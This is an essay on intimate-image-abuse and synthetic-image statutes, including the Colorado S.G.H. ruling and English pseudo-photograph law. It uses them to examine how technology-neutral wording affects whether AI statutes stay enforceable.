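# What intimate-image-abuse law teaches about writing AI statutes that stay enforceable

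## Intimate-image-abuse law and how courts read criminal definitions

Intimate image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual or nude image of a person without that person's consent. Every US state now treats at least some of it as a crime, as do Canada, Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Newspapers and older laws call part of it "revenge porn", which describes it poorly. Sales and Magaldi (2020), in *Deconstructing the Statutory Landscape of "Revenge Porn"*, cite a 2017 survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a US campaign group. In that survey, 79 per cent of people who had shared such images said they were "just sharing images with friends", and only 12 per cent had revenge in mind.

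Legislatures wrote the first intimate-image-abuse laws with cameras in mind. Editing software, and later generative AI, let anyone with a phone make convincing pictures of things that never happened. Prosecutors then had to argue that words such as "photograph", "recording" and "reproduced" covered those pictures, and they did not always succeed. People who draft AI statutes face a harder version of this problem, because the technology will probably have changed before the first case reaches a judge. It therefore helps to know which of the older wordings lasted.

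Here, an authentic image is one that a camera captured from a real scene, with no later change to what it shows of the person. A synthetic image, popularly called a "deepfake", is one that someone has generated or altered, wholly or partly, so that it shows something no camera captured.

### The parts of an offence

A criminal statute lists the elements of an offense, and the prosecution has to prove every one. If it can't prove one of them, the charge fails, however bad the conduct was.

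*Better Than Revenge* (Stonefelt, 2026) identifies New Jersey's statute as the first in the United States. The statute puts most of the usual elements in one long sentence. Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2013), *Invasion of privacy, degree of crime; defenses, privileges*, a person commits a crime if, knowing that he has no licence or privilege to do so, he discloses "any photograph, film, videotape, recording or any other reproduction" that shows someone with intimate parts exposed or taking part in a sexual act, unless the person shown has agreed to the disclosure.

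New Jersey's drafters named four kinds of picture that the offence covers, then added "any other reproduction" to catch whatever the list left out. Lawyers call this a residual clause, and much of the later litigation was about how broadly to read such clauses. New Jersey's text describes the person shown only as "another person", but Illinois and Minnesota also require that viewers can identify that person, from the image itself or from information displayed with it, as the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) explains in *An Update on the Legal Landscape of Revenge Porn* (2021).

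New Jersey's statute prohibits disclosure, which it defines with seventeen verbs, from "sell" to "offer". Newer laws often also cover threats to share an image, and some cover making one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, for instance, made it an offence in England and Wales to create or solicit an intimate image without consent, according to *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

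The mental element of a crime is what the accused must have known, intended or been reckless about. New Jersey requires that the accused knew they had no right to disclose the image. Vermont is much stricter and requires an intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce. On consent, Illinois requires only that the accused should have known the person had not agreed.

In New Jersey, consent means consent to the disclosure, so agreeing to pose for a partner is not agreeing to publication. The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* of 2025 defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud or coercion. Exceptions protect people with a good reason to show an image. Minnesota has seven, including exceptions for reports of unlawful conduct, matters of public interest, and scientific or educational use. Penalties vary widely. New Jersey allows a fine of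 up to $30,000 on top of the ordinary punishment for a third-degree crime. For synthetic images, Bailie lists maximum prison terms of two years under US federal law, seven years in South Korea for making such an image, and ten years in Canada.

Some legislatures also require proof that the image came from circumstances in which the person could reasonably expect privacy. This requirement is easy to apply to a photograph taken in a bedroom but awkward when software produced the picture from a holiday snapshot.

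Sales and Magaldi argue that every additional element lets more abusers escape, and that the best statutes stay close to the bare question of consent. They are right that each added element narrows the offence, but drafters cannot freely remove elements, because US courts have upheld these laws against free-speech challenges partly because of them. According to NAAG, Minnesota's supreme court relied on the detailed definition of the image, the requirement of intent, the seven exemptions and the absence of consent.

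### Three waves of legislation

Laws on authentic intimate images came first. New Jersey enacted its statute in 2004 (its code lists it under the laws of 2003). In *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (DiResta, Franks and colleagues, 2025), Mary Anne Franks, president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, recalls that only three states had criminalised intimate-image abuse by 2013. By November 2021, the National Association of Attorneys General counted 48 states with such laws. In May 2025, South Carolina became the last state to pass one, according to the law firm C.A. Goldberg.

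In 2017, a Reddit user introduced the word "deepfake" for videos that placed celebrities' faces on other people's bodies, and laws on synthetic images began to appear around 2019. New York's experience suggests how quickly a new statute could become outdated. The state criminalised the sharing of intimate images in 2019. Between 2019 and 2021, more than a dozen women there discovered pornographic videos into which a former classmate had inserted their faces. As Mohlin (2025) recounts in *Synthetic Images, Authentic Harms*, no New York offence covered manipulated images of adults, and prosecutors could charge him over the images only because they found one video of an underage victim.

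By late 2025, 22 states had criminal laws on synthetic images, according to Mohlin. The president signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers both authentic and synthetic images, on 19 May 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Canada extended its intimate-image offence to synthetic images in 2026.

That year lawmakers also began to address nudification tools, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual one. Laws of this third kind target the software and its suppliers as well as the people who use it.

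### Why a court cannot simply update a definition

Judges are not expected to read statutes mechanically, but they have little room for interpretation in a criminal case. This limits a judge who sees that a synthetic image does the same harm as a photograph and may well want to treat it as one.

Courts start with the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, but they differ on when to consider its purpose. In *In re People of Int. of S.G.H* (2025), the Colorado Supreme Court held that an older child-exploitation statute did not reach AI-altered pictures. The court explained that it first gives words their plain meaning in context, avoiding absurd results, and applies unambiguous text as written. It considers the statute's history, its goals and the consequences of each reading only if the text is reasonably open to more than one reading.

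Canadian courts consider a law's purpose from the outset. In *R v MSK* (2026), the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia acquitted a man who had shared AI-made nudes. It followed precedents under which judges read a provision in its entire context and ordinary sense, in harmony with the Act's scheme and object and with Parliament's intent. Ordinary meaning is only the starting point, but a court may not pursue the objective "at all costs". Under either method, even a well-drafted statement of purpose at the head of an Act is unlikely to rescue a definition that plainly leaves something out.

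Strict construction, which US lawyers call lenity, is the rule that real ambiguity in a criminal statute is resolved in favor of the accused. Robert Diab, a law professor whom the Nova Scotia court quotes, points out that Canada's Supreme Court has departed from the rule where a narrow reading would produce arbitrary results or defeat the provision's purpose. Courts also often reach a narrow result without it. The Colorado Supreme Court ruled for the accused based on ordinary meaning and legislative history, and did not rest its decision on lenity. Drafters therefore need to cover new techniques as well as remove ambiguity, because even a clear definition fails if it omits the technique used.

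Fair notice is a separate concern. People must be able to find out in advance what would make them criminals, and the Nova Scotia court treats this as a principle of fundamental justice. Someone who makes a fake nude of an acquaintance probably knows that it is wrong, but much wrongful conduct is not criminal. A reading stretched to catch that person would also apply to people whose conduct is far less clear-cut, such as someone who has lightly retouched a picture, and they also need to know what the law prohibits.

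A legislature can broaden a criminal offence, but only for future acts, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The Colorado Supreme Court therefore refused to let prosecutors rely on an amendment that took effect after the acts in question. The same principle helps explain why judges are wary of broadening offences themselves. A court rules on something the accused has already done, so broadening the offence in his case would punish him retroactively, which the legislature itself cannot do.

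Prosecutors' one way around this is to argue that the amendment merely clarified what the old law already covered. That is harder in Colorado, where courts presume that an amendment changes the law. To decide whether the presumption holds, judges examine what legislators said when they passed the amendment, how they worded it, and whether the earlier text was ambiguous. The Nova Scotia court drew a similar inference from a bill that had not even passed, asking why Parliament would be amending the Code if it already covered these images. The prosecution's answer, that Parliament may want to strengthen a provision that already works, is reasonable in principle, but it did not persuade the judge. So when a legislature closes a gap, it gives the next defendant evidence that the gap existed, and conduct before the amendment will usually stay outside the offence permanently.

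### Civil and regulatory statutes

Much of this caution is specific to criminal law. A civil statute lets the victim sue for money or a court order, while a regulatory statute places duties on businesses and gives an agency the power to enforce them. Neither normally carries a prison sentence, and courts are more willing to read such laws broadly when that serves the laws' purpose. Agencies can also publish rules and guidance as technology changes, which gives businesses notice of their duties before a dispute arises. Retroactivity is much less of a concern with an order to remove a picture, because the order governs only what happens after it is issued.

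Courts accept strict liability, meaning liability without proof of any mental element, for many regulatory wrongs. But Sales and Magaldi conclude from the Supreme Court's 1952 decision in *Morissette v. United States* that an image-abuse crime with serious penalties and no mental element would be unconstitutional.

In practice, criminal and civil law overlap. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes publication a crime and also requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, a duty the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Invasion of privacy with photographs, films, videotapes, liability, civil action; damages, costs* (2013) gives victims a civil claim and repeats the wording of the crime almost exactly. When a criminal and a civil provision share a definition, US courts generally give it one meaning, so a narrow reading adopted to protect the accused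 can also narrow the civil remedy. Civil provisions are also subject to free-speech review. In a case that NAAG summarises, Vermont's supreme court noted that civil penalties raise the same concern as criminal ones about deterring lawful speech.

The lessons of the criminal cases apply fully whenever a legislature attaches a prison sentence to a technical definition, but somewhat less to the many AI statutes that are regulatory.

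### The rules applied to an invented case

Suppose a 2012 statute makes it a crime to share "a photograph of a naked person" without that person's consent. In 2024, a man takes a colleague's portrait from the staff directory, puts her face on a computer-generated naked body, and sends the image to coworkers.

The judge begins with the word "photograph", which ordinarily means a picture made when light strikes film or a sensor. Only the woman's face was captured that way. The prosecutor replies that people still call a picture a photograph after someone has edited it, and that is true of a portrait with a blemish removed. But the statute requires a photograph of a naked person, and no camera recorded this woman naked. The statute's purpose favours the prosecutor, since her humiliation is much the same whether a camera or a program produced the body. A court on the Colorado model considers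 purpose only if it first finds the words ambiguous. A Canadian judge considers it from the start, but still needs a reading that the words allow.

If the judge finds both readings plausible, strict construction gives the man the benefit of the narrower one. Fair notice also supports his case, because if he had looked up the statute in March 2024, he would have found a ban on photographs but no mention of composites or of how much editing turns a photograph into a composite.

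In 2025 the legislature replaces "a photograph" with "an image, however made". If the man sends the picture again in 2026, the state can convict him of that new act under the new law. It still cannot convict him for what he did in March 2024, and his lawyer will cite the amendment as proof that the old word was too narrow.

The colleague may do better by suing. A judge could more easily read "photographs" in a separate civil statute to include the composite, because the case concerns damages and an order to delete. But if that statute borrowed its definition from the criminal one, the judge would probably read it just as narrowly.

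### Why these laws are a useful test for AI drafting

New Jersey's 2004 list includes "videotape". In the roughly two decades since, prosecutors have asked courts to apply wording from that period to phone pictures, live video calls, face-swapped videos and the output of generative AI. Each new technique tested the wording, because defendants facing prison had every reason to look for weaknesses in it. Most statutes aimed at AI developers are too new to have been tested this way.

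The case record is limited because many defendants plead guilty, which leaves the definition untested, and a trial-level ruling such as Nova Scotia's does not bind other courts. But where the parties disputed a definition, the judge had to give written reasons, and these show drafters which word decided the case.

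## What "technology-neutral" means and the case for and against it

Words such as "videotape" date a statute, so experts often advise legislatures to write "technology-neutral" laws instead. The advice has official backing in Europe, and *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen 2025) traces it through EU technology law from the late 1990s to the AI Act. But its advocates mean different things by the term, as *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (Reed 2007) points out. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses 2007) counted more than four hundred articles that referred to technology-neutral laws and found that few discussed the ambiguity.

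### Four meanings of the phrase

*Structuring Techlaw*, by the US law professors Crootof and Ard (2021), credits Koops's *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) with separating four aims behind technology-neutral laws. A legislature may want to achieve a particular effect, to treat online and offline conduct alike, to avoid discriminating between technologies with similar effects, or to write a law that lasts. Treating online and offline conduct alike is a case of not discriminating between technologies, so those two aims can be combined. The list can then also include the plainest meaning of "technology-neutral", which is that the text names no technology.

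Wording can be technology-neutral to different degrees, depending on how specifically it names a technology. Crootof and Ard imagine four increasingly neutral rules for a park, which prohibit using an AK-47, using guns, using weapons, and doing anything that might hurt others. They also show that neutrality and vagueness are separate. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is exact, although it names no machine. A town ordinance telling people with leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" names the machine but is still vague. Drafters of criminal laws can therefore sometimes leave out the technology without leaving people to guess what the law prohibits.

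**Equal treatment of equivalent technologies.** Reed distinguishes rules that apply equally whatever technology someone uses from rules that cover one technology but treat all ways of implementing it equally. For example, a statute might apply only to electronic signatures but accept every kind of them. Most AI statutes can be neutral only in this narrower sense, because they single out AI but don't have to favour one method of building it.

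Applying the same test to every technology can still produce unequal results. Since 2002, European telecoms regulators have applied a single competition test to every kind of network. According to *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015), the test often leads them to impose access obligations on copper telephone networks that they do not impose on others.

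A rule that regulates effects rather than means sets a result and lets companies choose how to reach it. Engineers call this a performance standard. Maxwell and Bourreau think such standards generally promote innovation, but they also list drawbacks. A small company may not know which equipment will satisfy the standard, and a regulator may find compliance expensive to check. When a rule requires a certain component, it is much easier to follow, and compliance is much easier to check.

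**Durability** means that a law keeps working as technology changes, without frequent amendment. Unlike neutral wording, equal treatment and attention to effects, nobody can judge it by reading the statute on the day it passes, because it depends on future inventions.

### How one rule can be neutral and not last

Bennett Moses illustrates the difference with car brakes. Suppose a legislature requires every new vehicle to have anti-lock brakes. This rule excludes any other system that stops a car equally well, so the legislature rewrites it to require that a vehicle travelling at a given speed stop within a given distance on a wet road. The new rule names no braking technology, treats existing systems fairly and regulates a result.

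Then a manufacturer builds a car with mediocre brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The car is safe, which was the point of the law, but it is illegal because the stopping-distance rule was based on the assumption that cars protect people by stopping.

The legislature could set a more general goal and require cars to avoid harmful collisions, but Bennett Moses can imagine vehicles that this wording would also miss. The only rule certain to treat every future vehicle fairly would be something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", and no manufacturer would know how to comply with that.

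Old property law contains a real example, unlike the hypothetical car. Landowners traditionally owned the air above their land "up to the heavens". Crootof and Ard observe that this doctrine mentions no technology, yet it rested on the assumption that nobody could make practical use of the air. Once aeroplanes arrived, US courts rejected the doctrine as outdated.

A definition of an intimate image can avoid naming any technology and still become outdated. For example, a statute that covers "any image that records a person's naked body" treats film cameras, phones and webcams alike. But "records" implies that a real naked body was captured, so the statute probably misses synthetic images. A clumsier statute that listed photographs, drawings and computer-generated pictures would name specific technologies, but it might well last longer.

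### The argument for neutrality

The usual argument for technology-neutral statutes is that technology changes faster than legislatures act, while the harm stays the same whichever technique causes it, so legislatures should define the harm and leave out the technique.

An example from American surveillance law supports the argument. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set stricter conditions for intercepting calls carried by wire than for many international calls carried by radio. The way a call travelled was a technical proxy, meaning a technical feature that stands in for what the legislature cares about. Here, that was whether the government was listening to people inside the United States. Intelligence officials later told Congress that international calls had moved from satellites to undersea cables, and that they were having to get court orders to monitor foreigners overseas.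 The move to cables had not changed the privacy interests at stake, and in 2008 Congress dropped the distinction for foreign targets abroad.

Two examples from copyright law favor technology-neutral wording. The US Copyright Act applies to copies made "by any method now known or later developed", so it covered digital copying without amendment. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but Congress wrote it around the digital tapes of the day. As Bennett Moses notes, copying then moved largely to the internet, and the Act has provided no compensation for most of that copying.

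### Does technology outrun legislatures?

Legislation often lags behind technology. The word "deepfake" appeared in 2017, but publishing a synthetic intimate image did not become a federal crime in the United States until 2025, and Canada extended its offence to such images only in 2026. Delay is especially harmful in criminal law because amendments do not apply to earlier conduct.

The premise is less sweeping than it sounds, though. Bennett Moses points out that most inventions need no legal response. The electric can opener, for example, required no change to any statute. When an invention does leave a gap in the law, it matters whether the drafters could have foreseen it.

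Bennett Moses separates two sources of uncertainty, both of which philosophers have called "open texture". The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart was concerned with words that are clear at the centre and vague at the edges. "Vehicle" plainly covers a car but may or may not cover a bicycle, and a careful drafter can settle the question by stating whether it does. Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of language, thought that no definition could settle every future case, because something nobody had considered can always arise. In 1800, no legislator would have thought to define "mother". The word became ambiguous when in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth.

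Careful drafting helps with Hart's problem but does little about Waismann's. Much of the trouble with intimate images looks like Hart's. Photoshop went on sale in 1990, so legislators writing in the 2000s could have known that people edit pictures and asked whether "photograph" covered the result. They would have found it much harder to foresee software that turns one clothed snapshot into a convincing nude. Ordinary care could have prevented the gap for edited pictures, and neutral wording is good at closing gaps of that kind.

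### Does the harm stay the same?

This is the weaker premise. It holds for the victim's humiliation, the injury most people think of first, but the scale, cost and character of a harm can all change with the means used to cause it.

Someone must have an authentic intimate image before they can share it, but they can make a synthetic one from an ordinary portrait. Almost anyone with a picture online is therefore a possible victim, and one person can target many acquaintances, as happened to more than a dozen women in New York. Making a convincing fake also used to take skill and hours of work, which limited the number of offenders.

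The wrong also differs, because an authentic image discloses something private and true, while a synthetic one suggests something false. It may matter whether viewers believe a synthetic image, but that question hardly arises when an ex-partner publishes a real photograph.

A difference in cost alone can justify separate rules for different technologies. Bennett Moses gives the example of unsolicited faxes, which a legislature might reasonably restrict more than unsolicited emails because the costs differ. In image-abuse law, one definition can serve for sharing, where the main reason for the law is humiliation. The same definition may not be enough for rules on making images or supplying the software, where the concern is largely that abuse has become so cheap.

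Technical change can also remove a harm. Crootof and Ard mention laws that require truck drivers to take regular rest stops. If such a law covers every truck, it also makes self-driving trucks stop, even though nobody on board needs to rest. Conversely, the 2008 surveillance amendment covers any means of communication people adopt in future, even one that reveals far more about them than a telephone call does. Neutral wording applies an old balance between interests to new facts, and sometimes that balance no longer makes sense.

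### What happens when a legislature defines the harm

The advice to "define the harm" would be ambiguous even if both premises were sound. A legislature could describe the harmful thing, such as an image that appears to show an identifiable person naked, or it could make harm an element of the offence, so that prosecutors must prove that the victim suffered distress or that the accused intended it. Neither version specifies the technique used to make the image, but the second gives the defence more to contest and may let off the man who was "just sharing images with friends".

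The broad wording of a technology-neutral rule also shifts power from the legislature to the companies, prosecutors, regulators and judges who decide what the rule covers as new cases come up. Lawmakers keep most of that power when they write a specific rule, as Crootof and Ard explain. The shift has an advantage, since a judge in 2026 knows what the software does, which a legislator in 2004 did not know.

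But later readers may apply the words to matters far from their purpose. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what their users post, and courts agree that its purpose is to promote free speech. Airbnb has invoked it against restrictions on short-term rentals.

Legislators sometimes choose broad words because they disagree. Crootof and Ard cite the proposal that weapons should remain under "meaningful human control", which many governments can support because they understand it so differently. A court or an agency has to settle the disagreement later.

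Ojanen finds a similar transfer of power in the EU's AI Act. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, and leaves the technical details to private standards bodies. Industry has a strong position in those bodies, and Ojanen worries that they will make political choices about safety and fundamental rights and present them as engineering decisions. This concern seems justified, although having a parliament write accuracy tests for every kind of system is not attractive either.

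In criminal law, the main problem is notice. Crootof and Ard see clarity as the great strength of laws that name their technology, such as bans on particular weapons or drugs, and connect it to lenity. Broad wording may also catch satire, art or journalism, and US courts limit how broad a legislature can make it.

Long American experience with copyright has not settled the argument. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, challenged the premise that treating old and new technologies alike will future-proof copyright law. A reply, *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of the criticism but attributes some of the errors to courts that did not follow the neutral approach faithfully. That may be a fair defence of the principle, but it is little help to drafters, who cannot control how courts apply a statute. It is also consistent with Bennett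 Moses's view that neutrality is achievable for a whole legal system, with its agencies, courts and law-reform bodies, but often not for a single statute.

### The case for naming the technology and replacing the law often

If broad wording has these costs, a legislature could name the technology it is worried about, accept that the law will become outdated, and plan to write another. The best reason to do this is that legislators know least about a technology when it is new. A mistake in a narrow law does less damage than one in a broad law, and a narrow law stops mattering when people move on to something else. Crootof and Ard take this point from Paul Ohm, a law professor who opposes technology-neutral surveillance laws. Ohm observes that a law about telephones will not govern the internet, so it in effect expires when people change technologies, whereas legislators writing a fixed sunset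 clause have to guess the date. When the law lapses, elected legislators must look at the subject again and decide whether they want the old rule for the new technology.

The AI Act gives this view some support. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended use, which seemed neutral. But ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had no single intended use, so legislators added obligations specifically for general-purpose models. France, Germany and Italy objected that a two-tier scheme would breach the Act's neutrality, and industry groups objected on similar grounds. Ojanen concludes that the specific rules nonetheless made the Act more future-proof, because without them it would not have covered the most important new systems.

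Ojanen is right about the scope of the Act, but legislators were lucky that ChatGPT arrived while they were still negotiating. Had it arrived two years after the Act passed, they would have had to reopen the law. The episode is good evidence that use-based wording can contain a hidden assumption, in this case that every AI system has a purpose, but much weaker evidence that legislatures replace specific laws promptly.

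Technology-specific laws often stay in force after the technology has changed. New York still requires a seat for the operator in passenger lifts, decades after most lifts stopped needing operators. Companies can also evade specific laws by redesigning a product to fall just outside the definition. Crootof and Ard warn that well-organised lobbies can get narrow, self-serving rules passed without much notice. After intensive lobbying, California adopted a separate regime for ride-hailing companies that imposed fewer duties than its taxi laws did.

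The most serious reply to Ohm's argument is that when a specific law becomes outdated, who suffers depends on what the law does. Suppose that a statute lets the police intercept telephone calls, and suspects switch to another channel. If the police need statutory authority to intercept the new channel, they must ask the legislature for it, and the state is at a disadvantage in the meantime. When an offence fails to cover a new technology, victims go without its protection until the legislature acts. Ohm's argument is therefore strongest for laws that give officials powers, and weakest for laws that protect one private person from another. Rules for AI developers are somewhere in between. An agency with the power to update a definition can shorten the gap in coverage, but only for conduct after the update.

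Some would write neither kind of statute. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that new technologies repeatedly provoke fear and then hasty legislation, which protects established companies and replaces old principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". It recommends relying on the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. This is reasonable advice for many civil disputes, and a victim of image abuse may have a claim under existing privacy or defamation law. It does not help much with crime, because modern courts generally leave creating new offences to legislatures.

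Several scholars recommend a mixture of technology-neutral and technology-specific law. Koops would let legislation abstract from particular technologies only as far as it still gives people enough legal certainty, and suggests combining abstract and concrete rules and reviewing them periodically. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013) argue that technology-specific law must sometimes compensate for the effects of neutral law. Bennett Moses advises drafters to aim for the most general goal at which the law still works in practice. In the brake example, that goal would be more general than requiring anti-lock brakes but much less general than preserving human life.

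### A working definition

A provision is technology-neutral if it applies regardless of the technical means someone used. This narrow definition is the most useful one for comparing statutes.

If two cases differ only in technique and a provision covers just one of them, it is not neutral between those techniques. "Photograph" is neutral between a film camera and a phone, but probably not between a phone and an image generator. "An image, however made" is neutral between all three. So is "a photograph, a drawing or any other image, however made", because it names two techniques but also covers images made by any other.

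On this definition, a law can be neutral only between particular techniques, and neutrality is not always desirable. A legislature may have good reason to treat two techniques differently, as with faxes and emails, and should then do so openly. A provision can also be neutral between every technique its drafters knew about and still fail when someone invents another.

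## Defining an image by how it is made

A definition by process classifies a thing by how someone made it, regardless of what it shows or does. "Photograph", "film" and "reproduction" are examples. This approach made sense while a camera was the only practical way to get a convincing picture of a real person naked. Whether a picture was a photograph was a plain question of fact, and nearly every picture that looked like a photograph was one. Editing software changed that, and in 2025 a state supreme court had to decide what the old words still covered.

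### The Colorado composites

In December 2023, Weldon Valley High School in Colorado received an automated alert about the email account of a fourteen-year-old student, whom the courts call S.G.H. Police searched his laptop and found nude images with the faces of three classmates. A detective concluded that S.G.H. had used a generative-AI tool to combine ordinary photographs of the girls, in which they were clothed, with computer-generated nudity.

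Prosecutors brought six charges of sexual exploitation of a child, two for each classmate. Three were for making the images and three for possessing them, but all six required the images to be "sexually exploitative material". The statute's definition listed photographs, motion pictures, videos, recordings and broadcasts of moving images, livestreams, prints, negatives and slides, and ended with a catch-all for "other mechanically, electronically, chemically, or digitally reproduced visual material".

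The trial judge refused to dismiss the six charges, and seems to have relied heavily on the statute's opening declaration about the need to protect children from exploitation. In October 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and ordered him to dismiss them all.

In their brief, the prosecutors focused on the statute's verbs: it was a crime to prepare, produce or make the material, and S.G.H. had allegedly done all three. The court replied that making something is a crime under this statute only if it fits the definition, and the prosecutors never identified in their brief which of the listed media the images were.

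The court considered the images not to be photographs, even if they looked like them. It relied on a dictionary definition of photography as exposing a sensitive surface, such as film or an optical sensor, to radiant energy, and said that these images did not originate that way. That is only partly true, since a camera had captured the girls' faces. The images were composites with more than one origin, and the word "photograph" does not specify how much of a picture must come from a camera.

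The other named media were also ruled out, so only the residual clause remained. The images were plainly digital, so the case depended on whether S.G.H. had "reproduced" them. At oral argument the prosecutor contended that he had, arguing that the images drew on "real human intimate parts" (The Denver Gazette, 2025), presumably those in the pictures used to build the AI tool. Even if so, those parts would have belonged to strangers, not to the classmates.

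The court found seven dictionary senses of "reproduce" and used the statute's history to choose among them. The word entered the statute in 1979, and legislators added "digitally" in 1998. An official summary of the 1998 bill described its aim as stopping the distribution of forbidden images by digital means. The court inferred that the legislators had been thinking of digital copies of existing images, not new images made digitally. It also noticed that the legislature had used "produces" for the prohibited conduct but "reproduced" for the material, and assumed the difference was deliberate.

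The court's other historical argument is less persuasive. It thought it "all but impossible" that legislators in 1998 had envisioned images made with generative AI. That is no doubt true, but a residual clause exists to cover things its drafters did not envision. If it covered only what they foresaw, it would add very little to the list. Legislators also didn't need to foresee generative AI to think of composites, since Photoshop was already on sale.

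Finally, the court compared the residual clause with the list before it. Photographs, motion pictures, videos and the rest "faithfully capture a visual image", it said, so "reproduced" must also imply fidelity to a source. S.G.H.'s images were distortions and fabrications. This argument makes the decision important beyond this case, because many older statutes have similar lists. But the court overstated what the items have in common. An animated cartoon is a motion picture and an etching is a print, and neither captures a real scene.

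### Would "produced" have changed the result?

The word "produced" would probably have changed the result on this point. The court described the images as "digitally produced", and much of its reasoning depends on the prefix "re-". Producing a thing does not imply that an original exists. A judge could still have read "produced" narrowly because the named media mostly come from cameras, but the defence would have had a much harder argument.

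The prosecution would then have had to satisfy the rest of the definition, which required the material to depict a child in explicit sexual conduct. S.G.H. argued that his images showed no real naked child, because a computer had generated the intimate parts and they looked like an adult's. The court did not need to decide that argument or his free-speech defence.

Changing one word would also have widened the statute a good deal. "Digitally produced visual material" includes a tablet drawing of an imaginary child, which US courts may protect as speech, so the legislature was right to look for something more specific.

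### What Colorado enacted, and why it came too late

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-288* (2025) kept the old list word for word and added a second paragraph. The new paragraph covers a realistic visual depiction "created, altered, or produced by digitization or computer-generated means" that shows an identifiable child, "in whole or in part", in explicit sexual conduct. "Digitization" includes realistic alteration using another person's images or computer-generated ones, whether by hand or by an automated process.

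The new wording still refers to how an image is made, but that requirement may exclude very little. Neighbouring sections of the act define "computer-generated" as made by digital software, including phone applications. Read literally, that includes every picture taken with a phone. If courts borrow this definition, the offence will be limited mostly by the words "realistic" and "identifiable", which concern what the picture shows. Prosecutors would then not have to prove how a picture of unknown origin was made. The act also rules out the defence that the defendant did not know whether the picture was synthetic.

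The new paragraph does not cover a composite made from parts of several real children if nobody can identify a child in it, because the final text requires an identifiable child. The bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had worried about offenders who make such composites. The version that the Colorado Senate passed would have covered them if they were obscene and indistinguishable from pictures of a real child.

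The amendment came too late to help the prosecution of S.G.H. The Supreme Court had taken up his case on 12 February 2025, according to its notice, *In Re* (2025). The governor signed the bill on 2 June, about eighteen months after the alleged acts, according to Plural Policy's *Intimate Digital Depictions Criminal & Civil Actions* (2025). The prosecutors therefore argued that the amendment had merely clarified the law.

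The legislative record contradicted them. At a committee hearing in April, Rodriguez had said that the new definition would help close "the technological loophole" and bring Colorado in line with thirty-seven other states. That was a sensible way to win votes, but risky while the case was pending. The Colorado Supreme Court added that the old text was not ambiguous, so the amendment had nothing to clarify. That seems to conflict with its finding that "reproduced" has several meanings. The court answered in a footnote that the legislators had left "reproduced" unchanged and written an entirely new paragraph, which they would not have done to clarify the word.

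Before the 2025 act, Colorado's legislature had already addressed synthetic images with better wording in another statute, but had not revised this definition to match. The offence of posting an adult's private images covered "real or simulated" intimate parts, and it was no defence that they were digitally created.

### Two rounds of English amendments

England is a useful example because Parliament kept one process word, "photograph", and extended it twice. The *Protection of Children Act 1978* made it an offence to take an indecent photograph of a child. Its definitions section covered films, copies, negatives and "any form of video-recording", all of which depend on a camera.

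In 1994 Parliament extended the definition of a photograph to include computer data that could be converted into one. This covered files on a disk, which are not obviously photographs, but not pictures that no camera had taken. For those, Parliament created the term "pseudo-photograph". The current *Interpretation* section defines this as an image, made "by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that "appears to be a photograph".

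A court applies the definition by judging what the picture appears to be, even though the wording mentions how an image is made. Parliament also changed the prohibited conduct. Section 1 of the *Protection of Children Act 1978* had covered taking a photograph or permitting someone to take one. Nobody "takes" a picture that software assembles, so the amendment inserted "or to make". Colorado had the opposite problem, because its verbs suited such pictures but its noun did not.

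The 1994 wording, written nearly thirty years before S.G.H. allegedly made the Colorado images, would very likely have covered them. It also addresses his argument about adult bodies. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the picture as showing a child, even if some physical characteristics are an adult's.

But "appears to be a photograph" still excludes harmful pictures that don't look like photographs. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), Bristol magistrates had convicted the defendant of making a pseudo-photograph by taping a piece of one photograph onto another. The conviction was overturned, as the title of the law firm Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo photograph* indicates, because the result looked like two pieces of paper taped together. A clean scan of the same collage might well have qualified. It seems odd that liability should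 depend on how well the pieces are joined, although a crude collage is also less likely to deceive anyone.

Tracings raised a similar difficulty, because a tracing of an indecent photograph, made in pencil or with software, would preserve much of the content without looking like a photograph. In 2008 Parliament extended the definition of "photograph" to include "a tracing or other image" derived from all or part of a photograph or pseudo-photograph, or from a combination of them. That arguably also covers the taped collage.

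The 2008 amendment returned to defining images by how they are made. It covers a tracing because of the image it was made from, so an identical picture drawn freehand falls outside it. The English definition now combines the term "photograph", a test of appearance and the phrase "derived from". Parliament had to supplement "photograph" within sixteen years. "Derived from" will be hard to apply whenever nobody can prove what an artist or a program worked from, which could well happen with AI tools whose users may never see the source pictures. The test of appearance is the part most likely to last, because it applies to the output of an AI image generator as easily as to a composite made in 1994.

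### A noun that lasted

Article 139h of the Dutch criminal code, in force since 2020, uses the more general term "image of a sexual nature" and does not list media. It is an offence to create such an image of a person without a right to do so, or to publish one knowing that this may harm the person.

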